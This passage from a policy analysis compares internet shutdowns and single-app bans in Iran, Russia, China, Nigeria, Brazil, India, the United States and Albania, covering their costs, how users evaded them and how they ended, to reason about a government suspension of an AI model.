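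The published cost totals are no use for the test. Every one of West's formulas multiplies by the number of days, so a shutdown that lasts twice as long automatically costs twice as much. The daily cost is a better measure. West's tables contain enough detail to work it out for two types of shutdown:

| Type, July 2015 to June 2016 | Number | Average length | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
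| National blocks on apps or services | 14 | 19.5 days | $3.8 million |
| National internet shutdowns | 36 | 0.5 days | $15.0 million |
| National internet shutdowns, without Iraq | 14 | 1.2 days | $5.0 million |

National shutdowns, the costlier type, ended much sooner than app blocks, but 22 of the 36 took place in Iraq and lasted three hours on average. Many, perhaps all, of those 22 were exam shutdowns, which end on schedule whatever they cost. Without Iraq, a day of national shutdown cost only slightly more than a day of app blocking, yet the app blocks lasted about 16 times as long.

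The comparison is still unfair in both directions. Several of the national shutdowns were in small or poor economies, such as Chad and the Republic of Congo, where $5 million is a lot of money. The two longest app blocks, in Morocco and Saudi Arabia, appear to have still been in place when West stopped counting, so they lasted longer than West recorded.

Comparing shutdowns within one country removes some of these differences. Tanzania's election blackout cost $72.3 million over five days, or about $14 million a day, according to COST estimates in CADE's *Tanzania’s election-period internet shutdown cost over US $238 million, report warns*. The country's block on X had cost $165.8 million since May 2025, probably about $1 million a day, and it stayed in force after the blackout ended. This fits the idea that governments keep cheap restrictions for longer, but it also fits the simpler explanation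 that the government needed the blackout only for the election and its aftermath.

Iran's two blackouts are harder to reconcile with the idea that cost makes governments relent. Each cost around $37 million a day. During the January blackout, which lasted 19 days, the University of Melbourne article argued that the regime could not keep imposing shutdowns indefinitely because each one was so expensive. Within weeks Iran had started another, which lasted 87 days and continued after the fighting ended, despite what Ynetnews describes as growing public pressure to restore access.

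Perhaps the government valued the second blackout more highly. Raleigh (2026), in *Why has Iran lifted the internet blackout now?*, argued that January's uprising, not the conflict, had caused it. If officials feared another uprising, they might have accepted losses that they would have refused for a lesser purpose. Costs may also have mattered more as they built up. Factnameh warned that small firms would use up their reserves and close permanently, and by May the government's own vice-president and the Chamber of Commerce had complained about the economic effects. The mounting costs could help explain why the committee voted to restore access, but if so, losses of billions of dollars took three months to have an effect.

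A handful of cases can't show whether cost makes governments relent. Governments consider cost when they choose the kind of shutdown, so a low-cost block may last for years because officials intended it to from the start. A proper test would compare shutdowns of the same type and purpose, measure daily cost as a share of the local economy, and include shutdowns that haven't ended. It would also need cost estimates that don't come from a formula, because West's method gives every platform block the same low cost relative to GDP, regardless of how much people there depended on the service.

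In these cases, cost most clearly affects how governments carry out a shutdown, as with Internet Pro in Iran. Top10VPN reports that Jordan limited its 2025 exam-season disruption to messaging apps around exam centres, for no more than 90 minutes at a time. Algeria appears to have dropped exam shutdowns that year, though the reason is unclear.

Some officials would accept greater disruption to keep control. On 30 September 2026, an Iranian deputy communications minister said that if Starlink's satellite internet became widespread, the state would have to cut off electricity instead of the internet in a crisis. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) describes this as an unusually direct admission that Iran's internet blackout had depended on networks the state physically controls.

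A government could reduce the pressure to lift an AI suspension with exemptions like Iran's, letting banks, hospitals and its own agencies keep using the model. The June 2026 settlement already left Mythos 5 available only to approved organisations. If the most influential customers kept their access, the people still cut off would be those least able to change officials' minds.

### What people would lose without AI

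West's method is poorly suited to estimating the cost of losing a chatbot, because many people use one for free and GDP mostly leaves out the value of things people don't pay for. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson have estimated the value of generative AI by asking Americans how much they would need to be paid to give it up for a month.

In this method, researchers offer people a choice between keeping the service and going without it for a payment that varies from person to person. If most refuse $10 and most accept $200, the typical value lies somewhere between, and with enough answers the researchers can estimate how many people would give it up at each price. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated an average value of about $98 a month for each of some 82 million adult users, or $97 billion for 2024, almost none of which appears in GDP.

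People usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. For many purposes, this makes asking what they would demand a flawed way to measure value, but it is the right question for a suspension order, which takes away something people already have. The average answer is less informative, because a few heavy users can raise it far above what most people would lose. The answers also cover only one month, and someone who could manage without AI for a month might not be able to for a year.

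More recent figures are higher. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026, or about $470 million a day, and reported that the value to the median user had tripled in a year. The estimate leaves out what businesses would lose, and it is not comparable with the shutdown totals, which measure lost output.

There is less evidence on businesses. Programmers in Italy produced much less for about two working days after ChatGPT became unavailable there in 2023, then recovered. A company that has built a product on one model would have to test a replacement and rewrite instructions for it, and might break promises to its customers in the meantime. If the replacement is already available through the same supplier, as Anthropic's other models were on Amazon and GitHub in June, the interruption could be short.

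### How a substitute shrinks the loss

The survey values describe losing every generative AI service at once. When an order covers only one, the user's loss is roughly the value of that service minus the value of the best one still available, plus the trouble of switching. Suppose someone would want $98 to give up AI for a month and gets $90 worth of use from the second-best chatbot. If the government suspends their favourite for three weeks, they lose:

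($98 − $90) × 21 / 30 = $5.60

They also lose the time it takes to move their work. Few people would join a protest over that. A specialist who finds the replacement only half as useful loses about $34 on the same assumptions, and much more if they earn their living with the model. An order covering all comparable models would cost the first user nearly $69 over the three weeks. All these numbers except the $98 are invented, but they illustrate why the scope of an order may matter more than the service's popularity.

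Top10VPN similarly stops counting the cost of a social media block after 365 days, assuming that users have moved elsewhere by then. That limit is arbitrary and too long for chatbots, since people can open an account with a rival in minutes. Instagram was harder to replace in Iran, where sellers lost their customers along with the app and the domestic alternatives gave the authorities access to private messages.

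Losses in a blackout can become more serious as people run out of savings and firms close. If a government suspends a single AI service, however, its users probably lose the most in the first few days and less each week as they adapt. Meanwhile, the provider's position worsens, because customers who switch to a competitor may not return. Pressure from users would therefore be strongest at the start, as the collapse prediction requires, but the longer the suspension lasted, the more its outcome would depend on what the provider was willing to concede.

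## How many people get around a block, and what that does to the order

In a June 2026 poll, about three-quarters of Iranian internet users said they used VPNs or similar tools to get past the state's filters, yet the filters stayed in place. Evasion on this scale could weaken an order by making it look futile, which would fit the collapse prediction. But it could also protect the order by giving the people most likely to complain a way around it.

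### What a surge in VPN demand measures

News reports about a block often mention a jump in demand for VPNs, as they did when Italians lost ChatGPT in 2023. WHMI's *Iran bleeds $1.56M every hour from internet blackout restrictions amid economic crisis* quotes Simon Migliano on a 579 per cent surge in Iran. Suppose that 10,000 Iranians normally look for a new VPN each day. The surge would raise that to:

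10,000 × (1 + 5.79) = 67,900

That is fewer than one in a thousand of Iran's roughly 90 million people. If the usual number were 200,000, the same percentage would mean almost 1.4 million people a day. We can't tell from the percentage alone which is closer to the truth.

In Russia, people installed VPN apps 14 times as often in March 2026 as a year earlier, according to CEPA. But in polls by the Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, the share of Russians who said they used VPNs was 36 per cent in both months. Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram* suggests that an official campaign against VPNs may have made people less willing to admit to using one, and puts the true share at 45 per cent or more. Even that would be a much smaller increase than the one in installations.

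Much of the gap probably comes from people replacing VPNs that the authorities have blocked, because each replacement counts as a new installation by the same person. In a poll by ACF (2026), the opposition group that Alexei Navalny founded, half of respondents reported trouble with VPNs. In two-thirds of those cases, the service had stopped working and they had to find another.

Surveys also measure VPN use differently. The Moscow Times (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 46 per cent of Russians had used a VPN at least once. Levada Center's *Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN* (2025) reports that 20 per cent used one regularly and another 16 per cent sometimes. ACF's figures were 13 per cent and 27 per cent respectively.

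Someone with a VPN may not use it to reach the newly blocked service at all. A better measure of evasion is retention, the share of a service's earlier users who still use it after the block:

retention = users after the block / users before it

### China's block on Instagram

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, apparently to keep pictures of protests in Hong Kong from reaching the mainland. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts measured how many users kept using Instagram after the block. People in mainland China now needed a VPN or a similar tool to open it, so anyone still posting from there must have been evading the block. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China.

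An average of 6,368 people in the sample posted each day before the block, and 3,376 did afterwards:

3,376 / 6,368 = 53 per cent

Those who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block, so they probably had more to lose by leaving. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 million and 16 million people evaded it, though the figure depends on guesses about how many users tag their location. People who tag their location may also be keener users than most, in which case 53 per cent is too high an estimate of the share of all Instagram users who stayed. The data cover only the first month.

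Many people then used their new tools to visit other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts in mainland China rose by more than 600 per cent on the day of the block, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, also jumped. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where people could still open both services, so interest in the protests is unlikely to explain the increase.

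Most of the newcomers had not come for politics. Almost 80 per cent of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. But by their second day, they mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. They expect it to be strongest when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and the state seldom punishes evasion. The block still reduced access to Instagram, which lost almost half its users. China never restored the service and within months made VPNs harder to use, although Hobbs and Roberts could not establish that the Instagram users had prompted this.

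People can also start looking for circumvention tools without a new block. In *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect when people wanted news about the pandemic.

### What people do with free access

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what happens when people who have not just lost a service receive a tool for bypassing censorship. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already used such tools. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest 18 months of free access to a fast, reliable tool that normally cost $25 a month.

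Only 55 per cent of those who received the tool and nothing else activated it. The students weren't simply ignoring free offers, because 86 per cent of a group who won a video-streaming subscription activated that. About 27 per cent of those who activated the evasion tool then hardly used it, which leaves:

0.55 × 0.73 ≈ 40 per cent

Fewer than 5 per cent of these active users regularly read foreign news sites.

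Other students also received four months of encouragement, beginning with newsletters about foreign news sites, which had little effect. They were then offered quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. The students started reading the site and continued after the payments stopped. About 23 per cent of the encouraged group later paid to renew their access. Yang told the American Economic Association that censorship depends on people's demand for information as well as its supply.

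The two Chinese studies are compatible. Instagram's users had lost something they opened every day, while the students were offered sites they had mostly learned to live without. People will go to some trouble to recover a service they used habitually, but many who never had the habit will ignore even a free tool for getting around the block. Evasion may therefore decline over a long block as more people grow up without the service. The students were unusually educated, though, and the results might differ among other Chinese people.

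### Russia in 2025 and 2026

Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025 and tightened its restrictions in stages. By early April 2026, Telegram's availability without a VPN had dropped to 5 per cent, according to OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026).

Several firms have estimated how many people kept using the two apps. OSW and Meduza's *Kommersant* (2026) report monthly Telegram figures from the audience research company Mediascope. The daily figures come from www1.ru's *Russians spend less time online* (2026), and the monthly WhatsApp figures come from Kommersant's *Аудитория WhatsApp на Android возобновила рост после начала блокировок в России* (2026).

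| Service and period | Measure | Before | After | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram, early 2026 to June 2026 | Monthly users | 94 million | 75.7 million | About 80% |
| Telegram, January to May 2026 | Daily users | 79 million | 40.2 million | 51% |
| WhatsApp, September 2025 to September 2026 | Monthly users | 82 million | 57.9 million | 71% |
| WhatsApp, January to May 2026 | Daily users | 45 million | 25.6 million | 57% |

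Telegram kept about four-fifths of its monthly users but only half its daily ones. Many people evidently still opened it occasionally but no longer used it every day. A monthly count therefore makes a block look much less effective than a daily count does.

Digital Budget, the source of Kommersant's figures, found that Telegram's monthly audience grew from 91 million to 114 million in the year to September 2026, but Mediascope's figure for June was 75.7 million. Growth over one summer could hardly explain the gap, so the two firms probably count users differently.

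It is also unclear how retention changes over time. CEPA reports that it falls the longer a block lasts, while Re: Russia describes a large initial drop followed by stability or even growth. WhatsApp's audience grew in July and August 2026 and slipped slightly in September, which fits Re: Russia's account better.

There are signs of a gateway effect in Russia too. BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reports that the daily reach of Instagram and Discord, which Russia also restricts, rose as Telegram's fell.

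Young people and the government's critics are the most likely to get around a block. In Levada's 2025 survey, 62 per cent of respondents under 24 used a VPN, as did 46 per cent of those who disapproved of Putin. The block on Telegram cut off the government's supporters more effectively than its opponents. When the app became hard to reach in March 2026, pro-government channels lost about 40 per cent of their views and opposition channels only 17 per cent, according to a newspaper count that OSW cites.

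### Iran with and without a connection

Filter.Watch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) compares two surveys of Iranian internet users by the polling agency ISPA. In June 2025, 78.6 per cent said they used circumvention tools, and a year later 74.4 per cent said so. The fall may not be real, because ISPA did the first survey by telephone for a trade association and the second in person for the communications ministry. Even in the ministry's survey, 71.5 per cent of users said they used foreign social media.

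These rates describe ordinary filtering, when people still have an international connection. One circumvention tool had nearly 9.6 million daily users in Iran at its peak in early 2026, according to War on the Rocks. Arab News' *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout* explains that such tools mostly stop working in a blackout because a VPN needs an existing connection.

Filter.Watch's *The Right to Internet* (2026) reports interviews with 20 Iranians during the second blackout. Those who gave estimates thought that between 10 and 40 per cent of the people they knew could still reach the global internet. A gigabyte of VPN data cost up to $17.65, or about 37 hours' pay at the minimum wage. The sample is too small to represent the country, but the accounts suggest that evasion, which most users had practised before the blackout, became something only a minority could afford.

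### Whether evasion ends an order

Russia's first attempt to ban Telegram is the best evidence that evasion can defeat an order. Roskomnadzor started blocking the app in 2018, failed to keep people off it and lifted the restrictions in 2020. But the government still wanted to ban the app. In the meantime it had passed a law requiring internet providers to install filtering equipment that it could control centrally, and by 2026 it was able to try again with much better technology.

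Elsewhere, blocking orders have lasted for years even though many people evaded them. More than half of the Instagram users in Hobbs and Roberts' sample stayed on Instagram after China blocked it, and China kept the block. Most Iranians evade their government's filters, which remain in place. Many people also evaded Nigeria's ban on Twitter and Brazil's ban on X, but both bans ended only after the company made commitments to the authorities.

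Comparing the lengths of blocks with high and low evasion would not show whether evasion shortens them. People have more time to find tools for getting around a long block, so evasion could be highest in the longest blocks even if it helped end some of the shorter ones.

Evasion may do more damage to an order by making it disruptive to enforce. On 3 April 2026, banking apps failed across Russia and turnstiles in the Moscow metro stopped accepting cards. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, and a Russian technology executive blamed the government's efforts to block VPNs, according to Re: Russia. Roskomnadzor reportedly told Russian media to remove articles that linked the failures to the blocking. A government may give up when enforcement disrupts services everyone needs, but Russia continued to block VPNs.

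### Whether evasion protects an order

The opposing claim is that evasion relieves the pressure on a government because the people who care most about the service no longer need to fight for it. China seems to fit this claim. Chen and Yang write that the state could disrupt VPNs much more thoroughly but usually chooses not to, presumably because businesses depend on them. In their study, the students who already had such tools came from richer and more politically connected families than the others. People with influence therefore had less reason to oppose the censorship.

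Iran's blackout sorted people in a similar way. Payande reports that a VPN typically cost less than $2 a month before the war. During the blackout, people whose income depended on the internet paid much more, while many others gave up and turned to satellite television or phone calls. One resident told DW that the system amounted to "a digital apartheid era". That resentment did not end the blackout quickly, but Iran's repression is at least as good an explanation for that as people getting around the block.

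Most Russians disapprove of the ban on Telegram, even though many evade it. ACF found that 61 per cent thought the ban was a step in the wrong direction and 7 per cent supported it. ACF campaigns against the government, but Levada also found that 55 per cent disapproved, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* (2026). Support for Putin's policies fell from 75.1 per cent in January to 67.8 per cent in early April in polls by the state-run company VCIOM, though the economy was also getting worse.

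The anger produced little protest. Organisers planned demonstrations in at least 28 cities for 29 March, but only several dozen people gathered at the site in Moscow, and police detained 17 of them. Meduza's *Total chaos* (2026) quotes a senior regional official who constantly used circumvention tools, as did "all his acquaintances". It also says that few Russians would risk arrest over everyday conveniences. Many people stayed home both because evasion had reduced the block to an inconvenience and because they feared the police.

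The Kremlin made concessions but kept the block on Telegram. It postponed a fee on foreign internet traffic, which would have made VPNs more expensive, until after September's parliamentary elections. It also delayed a plan to register every mobile phone, which CEPA describes as another measure against evasion. This suggests that public pressure can protect people's ability to get around a block without getting it lifted, although the approaching elections make it hard to generalise from this case.

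The claim that evasion protects an order best fits everyday filtering in China and Iran. It partly fits Russia, though Russia between 2018 and 2020 fits the opposite claim, that evasion ends an order. Nepal's 2025 ban fits neither, because the government withdrew it within days amid deadly protests. High evasion alone therefore seems a poor reason to expect a quick reversal.

### Evasion and substitution in an AI suspension

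None of these studies measured evasion of a block on an AI service, so what follows is inference. If a government ordered network operators to block one chatbot, the block would meet some of Hobbs and Roberts' conditions for a gateway effect, because the loss would be sudden and many countries would be unlikely to punish individual users. But most chatbots are easier to replace than Instagram was, so probably fewer than 53 per cent of users would keep using the blocked one.

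Messaging apps are harder to replace because a user's contacts have to move too. Turkey's BiP more than doubled its Russian audience in the second quarter of 2026, but only to 4.3 million. The state-backed app Max had 86.2 million monthly users in June, partly because officials pressured people to install it. Max and Telegram together had almost 162 million users in a country of about 146 million people, so at least 16 million must have used both. A chatbot user can switch without persuading anyone else to, and has less reason to keep two services.

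Iran's blackout offers a little evidence that some users may give up rather than switch when an order leaves only weak alternatives. Cut off from ChatGPT, some of Filter.Watch's interviewees turned to GapGPT, an Iranian chatbot. A 17-year-old said most students used it because they had little else, while an office worker called it "nowhere near the same". Another interviewee estimated that 90 per cent of people who had given up on the global internet hadn't adopted Iranian services.

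When the provider itself suspends a service, users have almost no way to evade the order, so most people could not come to ignore it, and users could not pay for a way around it. Switching to another model would then have much of the political effect that evasion has in a network block. Users who switched would have less reason to lobby for the old model, but critics could cite them as evidence that the order had achieved little.

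Switching to a substitute is legal, unlike evading the block, so the government would not have to choose between tolerating lawbreakers and spending more on enforcement. The remaining pressure on the government would come from people who could find no adequate replacement.

Open-weight models could produce a similar gateway effect. When Instagram was blocked, people learned to use tools that also opened other blocked sites. After a suspension, companies might learn to run open-weight models on their own computers, where a later order would be much harder to enforce and no provider would be watching for misuse. Chen and Yang's results suggest that most individuals would not bother. A company that had lost a model it depended on would have a stronger reason to do so, and might keep running its own after the government lifted the order.

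## Government bans on a single popular app

A ban on one app, like an order against an AI service, targets a company that can negotiate. Nigeria, Brazil, India, the United States and Albania all hold competitive elections, and each has cut off a popular social network since 2020. The American outage lasted 14 hours, while India's ban has lasted for years. Except in India, each dispute ended with the company making concessions or the government saying the company had made them.

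### Nigeria's ban on Twitter, 2021 to 2022

On 2 June 2021 Twitter deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari had threatened separatists by recalling Nigeria's civil war of the late 1960s. Two days later the information minister suspended Twitter, saying people were using it in ways that could undermine the country's existence. The government already resented the company, whose chief executive had publicly supported protests against police brutality in October 2020. Mobile operators blocked the site on 5 June on the regulator's instructions.

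The attorney general threatened to prosecute anyone who kept using Twitter, but many Nigerians, including politicians and pastors, continued to post through VPNs. On 12 June people protested in the streets over the ban and several other grievances, and police broke up the protests with tear gas. SERAP, a Nigerian campaign group, took the government to the ECOWAS Court, the regional court that had ruled against Togo's shutdown. On 22 June the court ordered the government not to prosecute people for using Twitter while the case continued. The order gave some protection to people who evaded the ban, but the operators kept blocking Twitter.

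Nigeria's government lifted its ban on Twitter on 13 January 2022, after 222 days. It said Twitter had agreed to register a Nigerian company, appoint a representative, pay local taxes and give officials a direct channel for reporting posts. None of these terms would restore the president's deleted post. The government had widened its demands during the dispute, which made it easier to find terms Twitter could accept and to call the result a success.

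In July 2022, six months after Nigeria lifted its suspension of Twitter, the ECOWAS Court ruled that the suspension had violated freedom of expression because no law or court order authorised it. The court told Nigeria to change its laws and not to repeat the ban.

### Brazil's block on X, 2024

Brazil's ban on X, formerly Twitter, came from Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on the Supreme Federal Court. He had ordered X to suspend accounts that he was investigating for spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused and closed its Brazilian office, which left the court with nobody in the country to hold responsible. Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a legal representative. When it did not, on 30 August 2024 he ordered internet providers to block X, relying on Brazil's internet law and its rules for foreign companies. A panel of five judges, including Moraes, unanimously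 upheld the order a few days later.

Moraes also set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. At first he also ordered Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but he withdrew that order within hours. Millions of people joined rival networks, mainly Bluesky and Threads. Supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro filled a São Paulo avenue on 7 September to demand that the Senate remove Moraes, but he kept the block in place.

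The court also froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts and took about 18 million reais from Starlink and X, both controlled by Elon Musk, to cover fines. In mid-September X briefly became available again after it changed how it routed its traffic, and Moraes threatened a fine of 5 million reais a day. X then complied by suspending the user accounts at issue, naming a representative and paying its remaining fines. It first sent the money to the wrong bank account, which delayed the platform's return by several days. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days.

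Brazil is the clearest example of an order that ended on the authorities' terms. X publicly refused every demand before the block and accepted them all afterwards, so the block and the fines evidently changed its position. The case also shows that the off-switch prediction requires an authority that can punish the company financially as well as cut off its users, as Moraes could.

### India's ban on TikTok

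On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese troops fought in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed border, and 20 Indian soldiers died. Two weeks later, India's technology ministry banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the government block online content to protect national security. TikTok had about 200 million Indian users, more than in any other country outside China.

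TikTok disappeared from India's app stores, and the company also stopped serving users there. Many people could not get around this with a VPN, because the app could recognise an Indian phone in other ways. The ban was therefore partly a suspension by the provider. Some creators lost their income, but there were no large protests, and many Indians supported a measure against China after the soldiers' deaths.

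Indian companies promoted or launched substitute short-video apps within days, and Instagram introduced its own, Reels, in India on 8 July. These businesses then had a reason to want the ban to continue. The ministry sent the Chinese companies a long list of questions about their data practices, found the answers unsatisfactory and made the ban permanent in January 2021. By August 2025 relations with China had improved, but when some users noticed that month that TikTok's website would open, the government said it had not unblocked the service.

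India had banned TikTok once before, in April 2019, when the Madras High Court ordered a ban on downloads because of pornography and the risk to children. The court lifted the order three weeks later, after the company described how it moderated videos. TikTok had the same Chinese owner then, but the complaint was about content, which the company could change. The 2020 complaint was about that ownership during a border conflict, which TikTok could not resolve by changing its videos.

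### The American TikTok law

Unlike India, the United States gave TikTok the chance to avoid a ban by finding a new owner. Donald Trump first tried to force a sale in 2020 by executive order, using emergency economic powers. TikTok and a group of its users sued separately, and both won temporary court orders against the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* (2025), the courts relied on an exception in the emergency law that stops a president from restricting "informational materials", and the court in TikTok's own case also relied on an exception for personal communications.

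Congress then passed a law specifically for the purpose, and President Joe Biden signed it in April 2024. The House had approved an earlier version by 352 votes to 65. The law gave TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, 270 days to sell. After that, app stores and hosting companies could not support the app, and a company that did so risked a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who gained access. For all of TikTok's 170 million users, the maximum would be:

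170 million × $5,000 = $850 billion

On 17 January 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) because the law served the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China. TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January, which put the United States on Access Now's list of countries with a first recorded shutdown in 2025. Rosson and Anthonio count the suspension of TikTok and ByteDance's other apps as a shutdown, but not the 2020 orders, which never took effect.

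The outage happened without government enforcement, because the hosting companies feared prosecution. Biden's officials had said they would leave enforcement to Trump, who was due to take office two days later. On the morning of 19 January, Trump promised on social media to pause the law and protect companies that supported TikTok. Oracle and Akamai, which provided technical services to TikTok, soon restored the app. In NHPR's *TikTok is back online in the U.S* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that these companies had "lost their minds", because a president-elect could not give them legal assurance.

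Apple and Google were more cautious and kept TikTok out of their stores until mid-February, so new users could not install it for almost four weeks, while existing users lost the app for 14 hours. The outages differed under the same law because the companies were willing to accept different amounts of legal risk. Access Now's figure covers only the 14-hour outage.

Users had little time to evade the ban. In the preceding week, the law had already driven many of them to Xiaohongshu, another Chinese app, which briefly topped the American download rankings and raised much the same concern about Chinese access to data. The outage ended too quickly to show whether they would have stayed.

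### From the outage to a sale

The law allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was well advanced and the parties had signed binding agreements. Trump instead ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, then kept renewing the pause. The last order, in September 2025, extended the pause by 120 days, to 23 January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

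The sale closed the day before. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX together took 45 per cent of the new American company. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors received nearly a third, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts thought it earned from American advertising in a year. ByteDance seems to have given up a valuable business, although it kept an interest in the recommendation algorithm, which it licenses to the new company.

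It is doubtful that this plan met the law's terms. Congress had required TikTok to end any operational relationship with companies under Chinese control, and a continuing licence looks like such a relationship. Trump's order nevertheless accepted the plan as a qualifying sale. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* defends this by arguing that Americans would own most of the company and control it.

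In July 2026 the Justice Department also decided that a separate ban on TikTok on government devices did not cover the new company, because ByteDance's minority stake did not amount to ownership. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objects that Americans are still using the same app officials had called dangerous, without having to download a new one. The article is openly hostile to the administration, but it identifies a real difficulty in judging these deals, since the same government required the concessions and decided whether they were sufficient.

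The law had formally been in effect for 368 days when the sale closed, and TikTok had been unavailable to its existing users for 14 hours of that time. Over the whole year, the case looks more like bargaining than the collapse that the outage alone would suggest, because the unused threat of a ban helped to produce a sale that Trump had first demanded in 2020. The case is poor evidence for the off-switch prediction, since the president chose not to carry out what Congress had ordered.

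### Why American support for a ban fell

Americans' support for banning TikTok was highest well before the ban took effect. Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked about it four times:

| Survey | Support a ban | Progress of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | No law yet |
| Autumn 2023 | 38% | No law yet |
| Summer 2024 | 32% | Congress had passed the law |
| February to March 2025 | 34% | The outage had ended and Trump had paused enforcement |

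Opposition to a TikTok ban rose from 22 to 32 per cent between the first and last surveys, according to Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025). Another 33 per cent were unsure in the last survey.

Fear of losing TikTok can explain only part of the decline in public support for a ban. Support had already fallen by 12 points before Congress passed anything, and it hardly moved after the outage. In summer 2024, half of Americans doubted that a ban would happen, according to South China Morning Post's *TikTok’s possible US ban losing support among Americans, Pew survey finds*.

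TikTok's growth explains even less. In early 2025 only 12 per cent of users supported a ban, compared with 45 per cent of non-users, so more users should mean less support. The share of adults using TikTok rose from 33 per cent in 2023 to 37 per cent in the figures that *TikTok use grows as ban support falls* (2026) reports. If opinion within each group had stayed at its 2025 level, this growth would have changed overall support from:

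(0.33 × 12) + (0.67 × 45) ≈ 34 per cent

to:

(0.37 × 12) + (0.63 × 45) ≈ 33 per cent

That is about one point, while actual support fell by 16. Pew also found that support had fallen among both users and non-users, so the change was not limited to people who would lose the app.

A fading sense of danger fits the figures better. The share of Americans who considered TikTok a national security threat fell from 59 per cent in May 2023 to 49 per cent in early 2025. Among opponents of a ban, 61 per cent cited a lack of evidence that TikTok was a threat as a major reason. The first survey took place in a month when Congress was questioning TikTok's chief executive and the supposed danger was prominent in the news, and no visible harm followed.

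Party loyalty probably mattered as well. NewsNation reports that 29 per cent of Democrats supported a ban in autumn 2023, and Pew found 30 per cent in early 2025. Overall support fell by four points over that period, so most of that decline must have come from Republicans. Trump came out against a ban in March 2024 and joined TikTok that June. The share of Republicans who called the app a major threat fell from 41 to 25 per cent between May 2023 and early 2025. Some of them may have followed Trump, but these polls did not track the same people over time and cannot show who changed their mind or why.

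Free speech was the most common major reason for opposing a ban, cited by 74 per cent of opponents, while 48 per cent cited harm to people who earn money on the app. Users and non-users cited free speech equally often. People might not raise the same objection to an order against a chatbot, because they do not use chatbots to address the public.

### Albania's ban on TikTok, 2025 to 2026

Albania banned TikTok after a classmate stabbed a 14-year-old boy to death in Tirana in November 2024. Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed TikTok and announced on 21 December that he would close it for a year. TikTok said the dispute had not begun on its platform.

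Rama claimed that 90 per cent of 65,000 parents supported the ban, according to International IDEA's *Prime Minister announces one-year TikTok ban* (2024). Kryeziu (2026), in *TikTok in Albania, ban ends*, describes more than 1,300 consultations, which would fit about 50 parents at each. The government never published its methods, and it had asked parents about an app that their children used more than they did. Opposition politicians suspected that Rama wanted to restrict campaigning before the parliamentary election in May 2025.

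The block began on 13 March 2025. Counter (2025) reports in *Albania TikTok ban to begin Thursday* that TikTok had about 1.5 million Albanian users, and that the regulator required internet providers to prove in writing that they had blocked it. But the block was easy to evade. Proton VPN reported usage 1,200 per cent above normal on the first day, and candidates from Rama's own party used TikTok during the election campaign.

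One student who kept using TikTok during Albania's ban said the company could have located him "very easily" but had no reason to, because it wanted as many users as possible (The Star, *Albania TikTok ban violated free speech, court rules*, 2026). In India, by contrast, TikTok helped to enforce the ban.

Albania's journalists' association and an investigative news organisation challenged the ban in the Constitutional Court. On 3 February 2026, two days before a hearing, the government repealed it. Its lawyer then argued that the judges no longer needed to decide the case, but on 11 March they ruled that the ban had violated freedom of expression and of the press.

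The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Periodic Newsletter March-April 2026* (2026) sets out two main faults in the ban. The cabinet imposed the restriction on its own, although the constitution requires a law for this, and it did not show that a complete block was the only effective way to protect children. The judges also criticised the lack of a transition period in which journalists could find other ways to reach their audiences. A business that suddenly loses an AI model could make a similar complaint, although it would have to rely on different rights.

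Rama presented the end of the ban as a successful bargain, saying TikTok had taken additional safety measures "precisely as a result of the ban". ThePrint's *Albania’s highest court says one-year ban of TikTok was unconstitutional* (2026) reports the same explanation from the government, but the government's lawyer admitted in court that the two sides had not completed a written agreement. Kryeziu quotes the digital rights researcher Megi Reçi, who found no public data showing whether TikTok had met the government's original conditions, such as age checks and moderation in Albanian.

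The timing suggests that the government wanted to avoid a ruling. Even so, the court case shortened the ban only slightly, because the ban was due to expire on 6 March anyway. Users had already spent 327 days either blocked or working around the block.

### What made some bans last

| Ban | Who ordered it | Length of the cut | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter in Nigeria | Ministers, without a law authorising it | 222 days | The government said Twitter had accepted its conditions |
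| X in Brazil | A Supreme Court judge | 39 days | X obeyed the court's orders and paid its fines |
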